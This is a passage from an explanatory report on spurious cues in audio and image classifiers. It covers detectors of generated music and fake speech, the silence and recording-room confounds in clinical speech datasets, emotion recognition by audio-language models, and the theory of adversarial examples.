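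Simple changes can also defeat a detector that works on unaltered tracks. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch, added white noise or recompressed the files, their CNN detected far fewer generated tracks, in some cases almost none. It still classified human-made tracks correctly, probably because it labelled any track without familiar traces as human-made. In *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) easily fooled a commercial detector by resampling tracks to 22,050 Hz, which removes everything above about 11,000 Hz.

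A real sign of AI generation can become unreliable when the playback speed changes. Playing a track 10% faster moves a peak at 8,000 Hz to 8,800 Hz. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, tested a peak detector on Suno v5 tracks played at random speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. Its F1 score, which combines the share of generated tracks it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, fell from 0.998 to 0.008, meaning it detected only about four in every thousand generated tracks.

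The peaks were still there, but in different places. Changing the speed by a factor *a* multiplies every frequency by *a*, and

log(*af*) = log *f* + log *a*.

On a logarithmic scale, every part of the pattern therefore moves by the same distance. Dugelay and colleagues built a detector that slides a learned pattern along this scale and uses the best match. Trained only on unaltered tracks, it reached an F1 score of 0.732 on speed-changed tracks. Training on speed-changed tracks raised this to 0.986. The detector still needs retraining for each new generator architecture.

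*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) considers another problem, which arises when songs combine human-made and generated parts. Adding human-made sound in the same frequency range makes the peaks stand out less, even though the generated part is still present.

The generator itself produces the peaks, so they are not spurious as the background noise was in the Alzheimer's recordings. But they indicate how a machine produced the waveform, not who composed the music. In the main experiment by Afchar and colleagues, every "generated" example was a human composition that had passed through a machine-learning component. A musician who stored a song with Encodec could therefore set off such a detector.

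### Changing the background events

Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, tested whether classifiers rely on background sounds. They studied few-shot classification, in which a model learns new classes from only a few labelled examples. They built the test as follows:

1. They took sounds from five existing collections and chose 38 foreground classes, such as pigs and chainsaws.
2. They paired each class with four unrelated backgrounds. The pig recordings, for example, went with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren.
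3. They mixed each pair with the background 8 decibels quieter, at about 40% of the foreground's amplitude.
4. Annotators rejected mixtures in which the background was inaudible, overwhelmed the foreground or contained unintended sounds. Of 50,116 mixtures, 16,378 remained.

Each test episode used five classes that were absent from training. The model received one or five labelled clips per class and then classified ten new clips from each. In matched episodes, each class had the same set of backgrounds in its labelled and new clips. In swapped episodes, the pairings changed, so a background from one class's labelled clips could appear in another class's new clips. The table gives results with five labelled clips per class, where random guessing would score 20%.

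| Sound model | How it classifies new clips | Matched | Swapped | Loss in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Nearest class average | 71.9% | 61.2% | 11 |
| Small CNN | Adjusts the whole network to the labelled clips | 69.1% | 64.9% | 4 |
| ResNet-12 | Nearest class average | 79.3% | 68.9% | 10 |
| ResNet-12 | Compares local parts of the spectrogram | 84.1% | 78.4% | 6 |
| CLAP, trained to match sounds with text | Nearest class average | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8 |
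| CLAP | Classifies all the new clips together | 97.4% | 95.7% | 2 |
| AudioMAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of spectrograms | Compares feature distributions | 93.6% | 75.0% | 19 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, an audio-language model | Nearest class average | 94.7% | 85.0% | 10 |

Large pretrained models were more accurate overall, but they still made more errors when the backgrounds changed. With the nearest-average method, CLAP's error rate rose from 4.7% to 13.0%. The best results came from a method that groups all 50 new clips before labelling them. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 2.6 points with the four large models in the main comparison, but it would be less useful for a device that must classify each sound as it arrives.

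More labelled clips often increased the loss. With the nearest-average method, CLAP lost 3.8 points with one clip per class and 8.3 with five, probably because one clip contains only one of a class's four backgrounds and five contain more. The loss also grew when the researchers made the backgrounds louder or reused them across more classes.

As a control, the researchers tested models on new clips that contained only the foreground sound. Accuracy was higher than with swapped backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. A familiar background therefore seems to have helped the models. If backgrounds only made the target harder to hear, accuracy would have been highest without them.

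However, removing the background also makes a clip less like the labelled mixtures. In the small CNN with the nearest-average method, the average size of the internal activity was 83 for clean clips and 59 for mixtures. This difference could cause a classifier that compares distances to make mistakes, even if it didn't recognise the background.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to such differences in the size of the activity vector, since backgrounds barely changed its direction. If so, comparing only directions should greatly reduce the loss. In one pair of similar methods, it reduced the loss from 12.7 to 6.0 points for the small CNN, but the loss rose slightly for the larger models, from 10.8 to 11.2 points for ResNet-12 and from 8.5 to 8.7 for CLAP. Differences in vector size therefore cannot be the main explanation for the larger models' losses. Small changes in direction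 may matter when classes are close together.

### Whether mixing exaggerates the problem

The researchers chose the 8-decibel difference because foreground sounds in noisy daily settings are, on average, about 7 to 8 decibels louder than the background. They also used CLAP to compare their mixtures with FSD50K, a collection of real recordings. For crows, the average representations of the mixtures and the real recordings had a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction, but for laughter and for sighs the similarity was only about 0.56. The mixtures lacked some effects of real rooms and were generally cleaner than the real recordings.

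This comparison addresses whether the mixtures sound realistic, but not whether real datasets link sounds and backgrounds as strongly. In *SpurAudio*, the experimenters chose the links and then changed them. If only 10% of ordinary test clips had swapped backgrounds, CLAP's nearest-average accuracy would be roughly

0.9 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 87.0% ≈ 94.5%,

less than one point below its matched score. The benchmark therefore shows that models readily learn an arbitrary link from a few examples, but probably overstates the average loss in settings where such links rarely change. The loss could still be large for someone who records pigs only in the rain and then uses the model on a dry day.

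### Spectrum or event

Researchers use "shortcut" for problems with both the spectrum and background events, but the studies changed different things, and the cues were related to the labels in different ways.

| Finding | What the experimenters changed | Relationship between the cue and the label |
|---|---|---|
| Genre labels change after filtering | Overall spectrum | Not identified by the filtering alone |
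| Genre systems use frequencies below 20 Hz | Inaudible part of the spectrum | Went with genre in GTZAN |
| Scene classifiers face new microphones | Overall spectrum | None when one device recorded every class |
| Detectors miss generated music at a new speed | Positions of spectral peaks | Peaks come from the generator |
| Few-shot classifiers lose accuracy with swapped backgrounds | Background events | Assigned by the experimenters |

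These two problems need different remedies. Training on randomly filtered recordings could make a model less sensitive to a new microphone, but it would not break a link between pigs and church bells. That would require recordings in which each sound occurs without the other.

Some backgrounds belong to both groups. Rain, wind and vacuum cleaners produce fairly steady noise, so adding them changes a recording's average spectrum as well as its events. A model that loses accuracy when the rain is removed may have recognised rain, or it may have relied only on the energy in certain frequency bands. Replacing the rain with artificial noise that has the same average spectrum would help distinguish these explanations.

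## Speech models tested on silence, recording conditions and wording

A speech classifier can predict a label from the pauses in a recording, where only the room and the equipment are audible, or from the meaning of the words, regardless of the voice. Researchers have tested how much classifiers rely on these cues when detecting synthetic speech, diagnosing illness and recognising emotion.

### Silence in tests for synthetic speech

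ASVspoof 2019 is a standard benchmark for programs that distinguish genuine from fake speech. In one half, the fakes are clips that a computer generated or converted from another voice. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine clips in this half have much longer silence at the beginning and end than the fakes. This is probably because engineers usually cut silence from the recordings they use to train speech generators, so the generators' output starts and stops abruptly.

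Researchers usually measure a detector by its equal error rate. The detector gives each clip a score, and clips above some threshold count as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine clips. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips rejected equals the share of fakes accepted. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% rejects 5% of genuine clips and accepts 5% of fakes at that threshold. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy would be misleading because about 90% of the benchmark's test clips are fake, and a program could reach about 90% accuracy by always answering "fake".

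Müller and colleagues gave a small network only the length of the silence at the start of each clip, and its equal error rate was 15.1%. Three larger networks that received the whole clip had error rates between 5.9% and 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silence or supplied random 2.4-second excerpts, none of the three had an error rate below 19%. In another experiment, the error rate of a network trained on complete clips rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test clips.

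As with silhouettes, the network may have lost a cue it relied on, or the input may have been unfamiliar. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated these causes by training and testing with and without silence, in all four combinations. They trained a small classifier on the activity of each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a general speech model whose weights they left unchanged. The table shows the equal error rates for one version of the layer 4 classifier.

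| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained without silence | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Trimming the silence from only the test clips raised the error by 6.3 percentage points. Trimming the training clips as well reduced this rise to 4.5 points, so unfamiliar input explains only 1.8 points of it. The remaining 4.5 points reflect information in the silence that the classifier could not get from the speech.

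At every layer of the model, trimming the test clips raised the error by 6.3 to 19.9 points for classifiers trained on complete clips, but by at most 4.1 points for those trained on trimmed clips.

This also affects research on how speech models work, in which researchers often compare layers to find where a model represents signs of synthesis. Elabid and Arar used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking of layers after trimming matched the original ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.58 means that 52 pairs kept their order and 14 reversed. Layer 5 remained the best, but the first two layers fell to near the bottom. Layer 1 had ranked high largely because it registered silence well, and in one version its error rose from 3.2% to 16.0% when both training and test clips lacked silence.

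### A cue that changes direction

Elabid and Arar also tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. The median silence at the start of the ASVspoof test clips was 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. The In-the-Wild medians were 0.00 seconds for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes.

Simple classifiers that received only the lengths of the silences had error rates of 18.8% and 23.4% on ASVspoof, depending on how quiet a passage had to be to count as silence. On In-the-Wild, their error rates were 49% and 58%, no better than guessing. Training and testing the WavLM classifiers without silence lowered their error on In-the-Wild for most layers, but the improvement was statistically clear in only 11 of 24 versions.

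The direction differs even within ASVspoof 2019. In its other half, the fakes simulate a recording played through a loudspeaker. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) found that a CNN had an error rate of 6.0% on the last four seconds of these clips and 10.8% on the first four. They also found that the fakes tended to have more silence at the end. Removing this silence from the test clips raised the 6.0% error to 19.8%. Removing it from the training clips as well gave an error of 12.9%.

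Genuine clips tend to contain more silence than fake ones in one half of the benchmark and less in the other. The length of the silence depends on how people prepared the clips, so it is a spurious cue.

### Length and content of silence

The sound within a silence may be better evidence than the silence's length. Müller and colleagues object to the unequal lengths, but they point out that silence in a genuine recording includes faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may fail to imitate. A detector that relies on their absence is using a real sign of synthesis.

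Trimming the silence removes both its length and its content, so it cannot show which one a detector used. The single-number network shows that length alone is informative, but a larger network might also use the content. Müller and colleagues found that also giving their larger networks the length did not improve the results. They suggest that the networks could already measure the length, but the result would be the same if the networks did not use it. A clearer test would give every clip the same amount of silence while keeping the original sound of that silence. If a detector then did better than on fully trimmed clips, the content must have helped.

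The simulated replays are a simpler case because every sample in the silence at the end was exactly zero, so there was no background noise that could reveal a loudspeaker.

Researchers can also decide in advance which signs a detector may use. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, built a detector from five small classifiers, each for one known fault of synthetic speech, such as an overly smooth spectrum or sudden jumps in pitch. They trained each classifier on genuine speech with the silence trimmed from both ends and the fault artificially added to half of it. Together, the five classifiers had an equal error rate of 19.8% on ASVspoof 2019.

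The researchers then added a sixth classifier that measured only the lengths of silences, and the error fell to about 12%. For one speech generator, the first five classifiers had given almost no evidence of synthesis, while the sixth gave very strong evidence. Negroni and colleagues treat the improvement as a sign of a shortcut. The detector with only the first five classifiers has a higher error rate but gives a better estimate of how well the five faults reveal fake speech.

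### Alzheimer's disease and the interviewer's voice

The Alzheimer's recordings described at the start of the report come from the Pitt corpus, in which participants describe a picture to an interviewer. If a model trained only on the silence between utterances can detect Alzheimer's, the recordings contain a cue outside the speech, but a model trained on speech might not use it. Liu and colleagues tested whether it would by training a model on the participants' speech and then giving it only the interviewers' speech. The model still identified which participants had Alzheimer's with 83.1% accuracy.

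The interviewer and participant in a Pitt recording shared a room and a microphone, which is a likelier explanation for most of the result than how the interviewer spoke. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, which would give the model some legitimate information, but accuracy was only 64.1% when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mandarin recordings of the same task.

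The Mandarin recordings also served as a control for the other tests:

| Recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, after the same processing | 80.7% | 58.8% |

The processing hardly changed the results for full Mandarin recordings, so it probably did not remove much real evidence of Alzheimer's. This makes it more likely that the drop from 97.2% to 82.0% on the Pitt recordings came from removing the recording cue.

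The 63.1% accuracy on processed silence is about what a program would achieve by always diagnosing Alzheimer's, since 168 of the 267 participants whose recordings the researchers selected from had the disease. Silence therefore contained almost no usable information after processing. The 82.0% for full recordings may reflect real signs of Alzheimer's in speech, although these tests cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

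### Five clinical datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other datasets. Four concern an illness, but the fifth, UCLASS, contains only recordings of people who stutter, so for that one the researchers predicted where each recording was made instead. They used software to find the parts of a recording without speech, joined them and trained a classifier on them.

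They report a weighted version of the F1 score used earlier for music detectors. If *P* (precision) is the share of detections that are correct and *R* (recall) is the share of cases detected, the score for each class is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size. The table gives results for the largest of their three sets of sound measurements.

| Dataset and label | Speakers | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
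|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO: dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 15 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ: depression | 275 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Neurovoz: Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS: recording site | 128 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

In four of the five datasets, classifiers given only the silence did about as well as those given the full recording, or better. Jouaiti and Ma conclude that such problems may be common in clinical speech research, but the evidence differs greatly between datasets.

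The classifier's score for detecting depression from silence is almost the same as a program would get by always answering "not depressed". Of the 275 people, 209 are not depressed, so such a program would have a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for depressed people would be 0. The weighted average would be 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66, compared with the classifier's 0.67 from silence. With these measurements, the classifier also scored only 0.66 on the full recording, so it had not clearly learned to detect depression from either.

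TORGO has too few speakers, and the researchers tested on only about a fifth of them, or three people. If one of the three sat closer to the microphone, the score could change considerably. Loudness was the most important measurement for the TORGO classifier. But when the researchers equalised the volume, the score for silence was still high, at 0.92 with a smaller set of measurements, so loudness cannot be the whole explanation.

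The "silence" may also have contained some speech. The software counted a passage as speech only when its confidence reached 0.8, unless it found no speech at that level. Dysarthria can make speech weak or slurred, and such speech could fall below this threshold.

MDVR-KCL does not fit the general conclusion. With one set of measurements, the score fell from 0.87 for full recordings to 0.52 for silence, and silence also scored lower than full recordings with the other two sets. Removing noise raised the first silence score to 0.87, which would be odd if the classifier relied on noise. With the other two sets, silence scored 0.60 and 0.54 after noise removal. The test group had only seven or eight people, so the 0.87 for silence may well be due to chance.

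Neurovoz provides better evidence of a recording cue. It has more speakers and nearly equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing would score about 0.5. Using only the silence gave a score of 0.71, almost as high as using the full recording, but removing noise from the silence lowered the score to 0.54. The result resembles that for the Pitt corpus, although Neurovoz's creators report recording everyone with the same equipment and in the same surroundings.

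The UCLASS results confirm that a classifier can recognise a recording site from silence. The score reached 0.89 with measurements from a pretrained speech model. This is a problem for diagnosis if patients and healthy people are recorded at different sites, because a classifier can then separate them by site, as when an X-ray classifier recognises the hospital.

Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the cues or show that all performance comes from them. Splitting the speakers into training and test sets many times would show how much the scores vary, which matters most for TORGO and MDVR-KCL.

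### COVID-19 and matched participants

Many researchers hoped that a phone could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers reporting evidence that this was possible, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then tested the idea on 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Each participant recorded coughs, sharp breaths and a sentence about afternoon tea.

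The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen infected person higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5. With participants randomly split into training and test sets, the best classifier reached 0.846 from the spoken sentence.

Because of how people joined the study, a classifier could do well by recognising anyone who sounded ill. Most participants from the national testing programme had taken a test because they had symptoms, while many uninfected participants came from a survey that invited people at random. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was therefore 0.66 among participants, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population.

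To prevent this, the researchers built a test set from matched groups. One group might contain women in their forties who joined through the same programme and had a cough but no sore throat. Each group had equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, so age, gender and the listed symptoms no longer predicted infection. On this test set of 1,814 people, the AUC fell to 0.619.

The classifier might have overlooked a subtler sign of COVID-19 because symptoms were so useful during training. The researchers checked this by also training on matched participants. The AUC rose only to 0.635, although this training set was much smaller.

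Part of what remained may not have come from the infection either. In one check, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that it used some difference other than infection, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms. They consider the result inconclusive.

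Unlike the background noise in the Pitt recordings, a cough can be a symptom of the disease being detected, so matching on symptoms removes some real effects of COVID-19 along with the recruitment bias. An AUC of 0.619 therefore means that the voice adds little to the symptoms a person can already report, not that it contains almost no sign of COVID-19.

The researchers simulated a general population in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A classifier that used reported symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the one that used sound. Combining them gave 0.787, so adding voice recordings would improve screening only slightly over asking people about their symptoms and personal details.

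### Emotion in words and in the voice

An audio-language model connects a sound-processing network to a language model so that it can answer questions about recordings. If someone says "I'm so happy" in a cheerful voice, such a model can identify the emotion from either the words or the tone. *LISTEN*, a benchmark that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separates the two with four kinds of test:

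- Emotionally neutral sentences, such as a statement of the time, spoken with different emotions
- Sentences whose words and tone express the same emotion
- Sarcastic lines from television, whose words and tone conflict
- Sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs

In the first three tests, the models receive the transcript, the recording or both, and choose from a list of five to ten emotions. Chen and colleagues tested six models, but one, Qwen3-Instruct, could only read transcripts. The table shows the accuracy of the other five and the score from always choosing the most common emotion.

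| Model | Neutral words: recording | Neutral words: recording and transcript | Matching words: recording | Conflicting words: recording | Conflicting words: recording and transcript | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 25.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 39.1% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
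| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 38.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Always the most common emotion | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

The neutral sentences give the clearest evidence that wording interferes with recognizing emotion in the voice. Models chose "neutral" far too often, even when the voice was emotional. Adding a transcript reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the unchanged recording already contained those words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved with a transcript.

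The conflict test is harder to interpret. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only when it also had the transcript. But the models tended to answer "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests they often noticed the sarcasm without identifying the emotion the annotators had chosen. Accuracy marks these partly correct answers as wrong, the same as answers that take the words literally. A score modelled on shape bias would distinguish them by counting how many answers match the words and how many match the tone.

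On sounds without words, every model scored lower than it would have by always choosing the most common emotion. Models don't have that information in advance, so their low scores do not prove that they detected nothing in the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7%, and Chen and colleagues calculated that it would have scored 9.3% by giving the same mix of answers at random. Still, because this test contains no words that could mislead a model, the low scores suggest that the models were also poor at interpreting sound, so a preference for words cannot explain all their mistakes.

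### Newer tests of tone

LISTEN tested models available in 2025, and later tests show that models vary widely. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles, so the words could not reveal the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the style correctly 53.7% of the time, while two other audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Chroma, scored 19.7% and 22.6%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Chroma answered "angry" for all seven versions of "Go to hell!", including the whispered and laughing ones. When a sentence named an emotion outright, all three models could give the same answer for every style.

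Part of the difficulty is using the information in a recording. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) compared models' answers when given a plain transcript, a recording, or a transcript with a note such as "with anger". Models did better with recordings than with plain transcripts, but best with the transcripts that included a note. The language model therefore made more use of information about tone when it came as text than when it came as sound.

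Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested models including OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on existing recordings, without staging conflicts between words and voice. They scored the words and the voice of each utterance for pleasantness, excitement and dominance, and used the distance between the two sets of scores to measure how much the words and voice disagreed. When gpt-audio-1.5 was given the recording, it was more likely to make errors on utterances with larger disagreements in acted sentences, television dialogue and spontaneous speech.

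The model still reached 90.7% accuracy on the acted sentences when it had both the recording and the transcript, and when the prompt described each emotion and explained how to resolve conflicts. But those sentences were written to express particular emotions, so the words revealed much of the answer, and the score does not show how well the model recognises tone.

An example meant to show a conflict between tone and words can still contain words that reveal the emotion. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) uses the angry line "Well done—now we're both trapped" to show how models can mistake sarcasm for happiness. "Well done" is positive, but "trapped" makes the speaker's situation clear, so a model could identify the anger from the text alone.

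*DEAF* (2026) separates sentences that name an emotion from sentences that only describe an emotional situation, and combines both with angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. It also includes recordings in which the words conflict with the background sound or with the speaker's apparent age or gender.

Wording is a relevant cue to emotion, unlike microphone noise, because people choose words to express their feelings. Listeners use both words and tone, though Jing and Laban cite research in which tone often had more influence, and they note that people find it hard to judge whether the two conflict. A system that identifies emotions mainly from words should be described that way. It can be useful for analysing what callers say, but its users should not expect it to detect that a caller who says "I'm fine" sounds frightened.

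### Choosing a test

The best way to separate a confound from a real sign is to vary one while keeping the other constant. Emotion researchers can do this by having an actor say the same sentence in several tones. If a model's answers change with the tone, the words cannot be the reason. Tests with neutral or identical words are easier to interpret than tests with sarcasm, where the correct emotion is open to dispute. The main weakness of using actors is that acted emotions may differ from spontaneous ones.

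A patient cannot record the same sentence with and without Alzheimer's disease, so the nearest equivalent is to record patients and healthy people in the same rooms, with the same equipment, in a random order. For existing recordings, matching is the strongest of these designs because it estimates how well a classifier works once specific differences between the groups are removed. But matching requires a large study, cannot remove differences that nobody measured, and can remove real effects of the disease.

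A silence-only test is a good first check because it needs no extra data. A high score reveals a problem with the recordings if the silence contains no faint speech and the score is well above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. A low score doesn't rule out a problem, since the room and microphone also affect the speech itself. Testing a trained model on the interviewer's voice comes closer to showing what the model relies on.

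Trimming the silence from clips shows whether a detector depends on it, especially when researchers test all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test clips. It cannot show whether the detector uses an accidental difference in the length of the silence or a real difference in its sound. To separate the two, researchers would have to equalise the lengths without changing how the silence sounds.

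## Adversarial examples and synthetic inputs

The tests described so far changed cues that people had thought of beforehand, such as texture, silence or background noise. A search program can instead look for the smallest alteration to an input that makes a network change its answer, or modify random noise until the network classifies it as a cat. Such searches can find cues that nobody would have thought to test.

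### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually imperceptibly to people, so that a model's answer changes. Let *x* be an image with the correct label *y*, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the network gives to label *c*. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

the label with the highest *p*(*c* | *x* + *δ*) is not *y*, and

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The second condition keeps the change small. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common limit for small photographs lets each value change by at most 8. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the limit. Researchers cannot test every such change, so they use strong search programs to look for ones that cause errors. The programs can miss some, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

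Most attacks use the network's gradients. The program calculates how each colour value affects the loss, shifts every value slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer, cuts back any change above the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this search during training and teaches the network the correct label for the altered images.

A simple example shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a linear classifier computes

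*s* = 5*x*_shape + 0.1(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₃₀₀₀)

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The shape feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other 3,000 inputs are fine details that vary randomly by about 0.1 and have nothing to do with the label. In ordinary pictures, the details change the score by only about 0.1 × 0.1 × √3,000 ≈ 0.5. But an attacker who lowers every detail by 0.03 lowers the score by 0.1 × 3,000 × 0.03 = 9. A cat's score then falls from about 5 to about −4, and the classifier answers "dog".

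This classifier gets all its accuracy from shape, yet it fails the first requirement for concept use because its answer changes while the cat stays the same. An adversarial example therefore proves that a network fails this requirement for at least one input. It does not show what the network relies on in ordinary pictures, because the search for such examples, like Sturm's search for music filters, keeps only the failures.

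### Patterns that people do not notice

In the example, the details that the attacker changed were useless for predicting the label. Many researchers saw adversarial examples similarly, as accidents of high-dimensional inputs or limited training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks often change patterns that do predict the label.

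They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *ρ*-useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, where *ρ* > 0.

It is *γ*-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, where *γ* > 0.

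A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and has the right sign in 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the allowed changes can move the feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. If they can move it by 2, its usefulness under attack falls to −1.2, so an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label.

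To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target label, such as "frog".
2. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a frog. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
3. They added the altered image to a new training set with the label "frog".
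4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In one version, each target label was random. In another, every class had a fixed target label, so all dogs were labelled "frog". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a simplified version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
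| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed labels give the clearest evidence. A network that had learned what the dogs in this training set look like would call ordinary dogs "frogs" and get almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must also resemble something in ordinary photographs of frogs, or they would not have helped the network recognise unaltered ones.

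The random version gives higher accuracy but is slightly weaker evidence, because the changes can also add a trace of features that people notice. In a follow-up cited by Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that these traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who had doubted the main result later replicated and extended it. The paper also discusses whether such features are real properties of objects.

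The result also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

### Defects of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples could have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many do. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then tested the altered images on four more ResNet-50s trained the same way from different random seeds. These other networks should also respond to a change that alters a real pattern in the data, but not to one that exploits a defect of the first network.

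Their measure divides the change in the four copies' average prediction by the typical difference between the copies' predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that altering the dog image changed the average prediction as much as replacing it with a typical frog image would, and a value near 0 means that the prediction hardly changed.

When colour values could change by at most 1, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. That share fell to 40% at a limit of 3, 15% at 5, and 0.2% at the common limit of 8. Very weak attacks therefore often exploit defects of one network, while stronger ones almost always use something that the copies share.

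Two checks support this distinction. Networks trained on examples designed not to fool the other copies scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, 86% of these examples returned to their original label, whereas 95% of standard adversarial examples kept the false one.

However, the copies had the same architecture as well as the same training data. A weakness caused by the architecture would affect all five networks, and the measure would count it as a pattern in the data.

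Crawford and colleagues qualified another of the 2019 findings. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which they took as evidence that the weakness comes largely from the data. In the replication, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a limit of 3 but only 2.0% at a limit of 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The network had apparently learned new non-robust features from the rebuilt images.

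### Features that share directions

A third explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This can work if few of the features are active at once. A layer with 500 units has only 500 perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than 500 features, their directions overlap slightly and activating one weakly activates others. Networks can learn to filter out this interference when it is small.

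Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit the overlap between features. If 200 features each overlap with a "frog" feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the frog feature. Together, these small changes may be enough to change the answer. They look like noise to people because the 200 features have little to do with frogs or with one another.

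They tested this on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed in more features overall and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks packed in.

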